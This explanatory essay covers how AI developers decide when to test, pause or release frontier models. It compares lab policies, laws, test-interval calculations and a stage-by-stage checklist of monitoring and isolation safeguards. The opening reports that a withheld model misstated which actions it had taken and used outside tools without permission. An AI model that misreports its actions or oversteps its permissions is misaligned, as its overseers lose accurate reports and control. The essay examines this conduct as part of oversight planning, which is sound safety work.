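On 28 September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused that month. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

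OpenAI could reach this decision by comparing the two models, without knowing exactly how often GPT-6.1 Astra would misbehave in real use. But standards can slip if a developer compares each model only with the last one. If it accepts any model that misbehaves up to 10% more often than its predecessor, the rate can rise by 61% over five releases. The developer also needs an absolute limit on the rate, which it should lower as models become able to do more damage.

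Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. A model can therefore pass every test of its own conduct and still not be ready for release, because the developer must also show that the filters, account checks and monitoring around it work against skilled attackers. The developer has to test these safeguards with the finished model, since a filter that works on one model's answers may miss another's.

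### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also gives a veto over large advances in ability to the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The August Risk Report also describes a review before internal deployment.

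Google DeepMind's policy starts from test results. Under its framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. In September 2025, the company also announced that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant capability threshold, and that it would extend such reviews to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research.

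These approaches can fail in different ways. A model could become much more capable between two of Anthropic's reports, whereas an alert threshold would catch the change as soon as someone ran the right test. But an alert threshold would miss a danger that no test covers, which the staff who write a broad report might notice. A developer could use both, with a report at fixed intervals and an extra review whenever a test result crosses its alert threshold.

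Neither approach guarantees a pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Nine months later, it delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for competitors to agree. This weakens the claim that a company can't slow down alone, at least for that long, but nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay.

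### How often to measure again

A test result applies to the model, tools and methods used, so a developer should test again when any of them changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes two such rules in OpenAI's commitments under EU law. OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

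A model can become dangerous between tests without anyone knowing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how well tests track a danger that grows over time. They find that testing can underestimate the danger or detect too late that it has crossed a threshold.

A simplified calculation shows how long the delay might be. Suppose testers run a test every T months, it catches a dangerous ability with probability s each time, and the results take a months to analyse. On average, the ability appears halfway between two tests, and each miss adds another T months:

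average lag = T/2 + T × (1 − s)/s + a.

With tests every six months, a 70% catch rate and one month of analysis, the lag is 3 + 2.6 + 1, or 6.6 months. In the table, the developer then needs two more months to put the safeguard in place, and the ability doubles every four months. All the figures are invented.

| Time between tests | Share caught each time | Average lag | Growth before the safeguard is ready |
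|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70% | 6.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| 6 months | 90% | 4.7 months | 3.2-fold |
| 3 months | 70% | 3.8 months | 2.7-fold |
| 3 months | 90% | 2.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| 1 month | 40% | 3.0 months | 2.4-fold |

A developer can use the last column to set an alert threshold. To have the safeguard ready in time on average, the developer in the top row should act when the ability reaches 1/4.4, or 23%, of the dangerous level. With tests every three months, it could wait until 37%. It should leave a larger margin, because the lag is often longer than average. At a 70% catch rate, there is a 9% chance of two misses in a row, which means a lag of at least 13 months if tests are six months apart.

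A cheap monthly screen that catches only 40% of dangerous models does almost as well here as a thorough test every three months, but only if its misses are random. If the screen misses an ability because it gives the model poor tools, it will keep missing that ability every month until somebody improves the test. A sensible schedule therefore combines frequent screens with occasional thorough tests that use the best methods available at the time. The developer should also rerun the thorough test early if outsiders get much better performance from the model than its own testers did.

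### What the law requires

Legal deadlines mostly concern release and internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to carry out lighter evaluations during development, at points they set in advance. They also agree to complete a full assessment of systemic risk before putting a model on the EU market, and normally to send the AI Office a report by then.

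California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessments to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

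New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Meeting California's deadlines doesn't guarantee meeting those in the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so a developer should check the final text of both before setting a release date.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use. Until legislators adopt such a rule, a developer could legally start a large training run with very little evidence that it is safe.

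### Checklist by stage

| Stage | What the developer can know | Safeguards that must already work | Evidence that should open the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts, results from earlier and smaller models, the state of its own defences | Weight security, isolated computers, monitoring, a named person who can stop the run | Isolation holds against the best existing models with added advantages; monitors catch planted misconduct; few estimated flaws remain |
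| First tests | Early scores, with the model's full ability still unknown | At least two independent layers of isolation; no live internet, real passwords or customer data; the same rules for contractors | No unexplained escapes or alarms; scores close to the forecast, or stronger isolation if they are higher |
| Larger training runs | How behaviour changes across runs of several sizes | Records nobody can alter, automatic pauses, tests at set points during the run | A written safety case that survives review by people with a veto, including one with no stake in the run |
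| Internal use | Best results from thorough elicitation; conduct in honeypot tests | Limited permissions, monitoring of all tool use, records of where the model's output goes | A trial period with enough monitored tasks; a known catch rate for the monitor; reports from outside assessors |
| Release | Conduct compared with the previous model; performance of filters against skilled attackers | Filters, account checks, a way to withdraw access, weight security that allows for theft attempts | Conduct within a fixed limit and no worse than before; safeguards tested on the finished model; legal reports ready |
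| After release | Real use, user reports, better methods from outsiders | Monitoring with planted positive controls; actions chosen in advance for each alarm level | Before any wider access: new tests after every important change, frequent screens, and a thorough test at a fixed interval |
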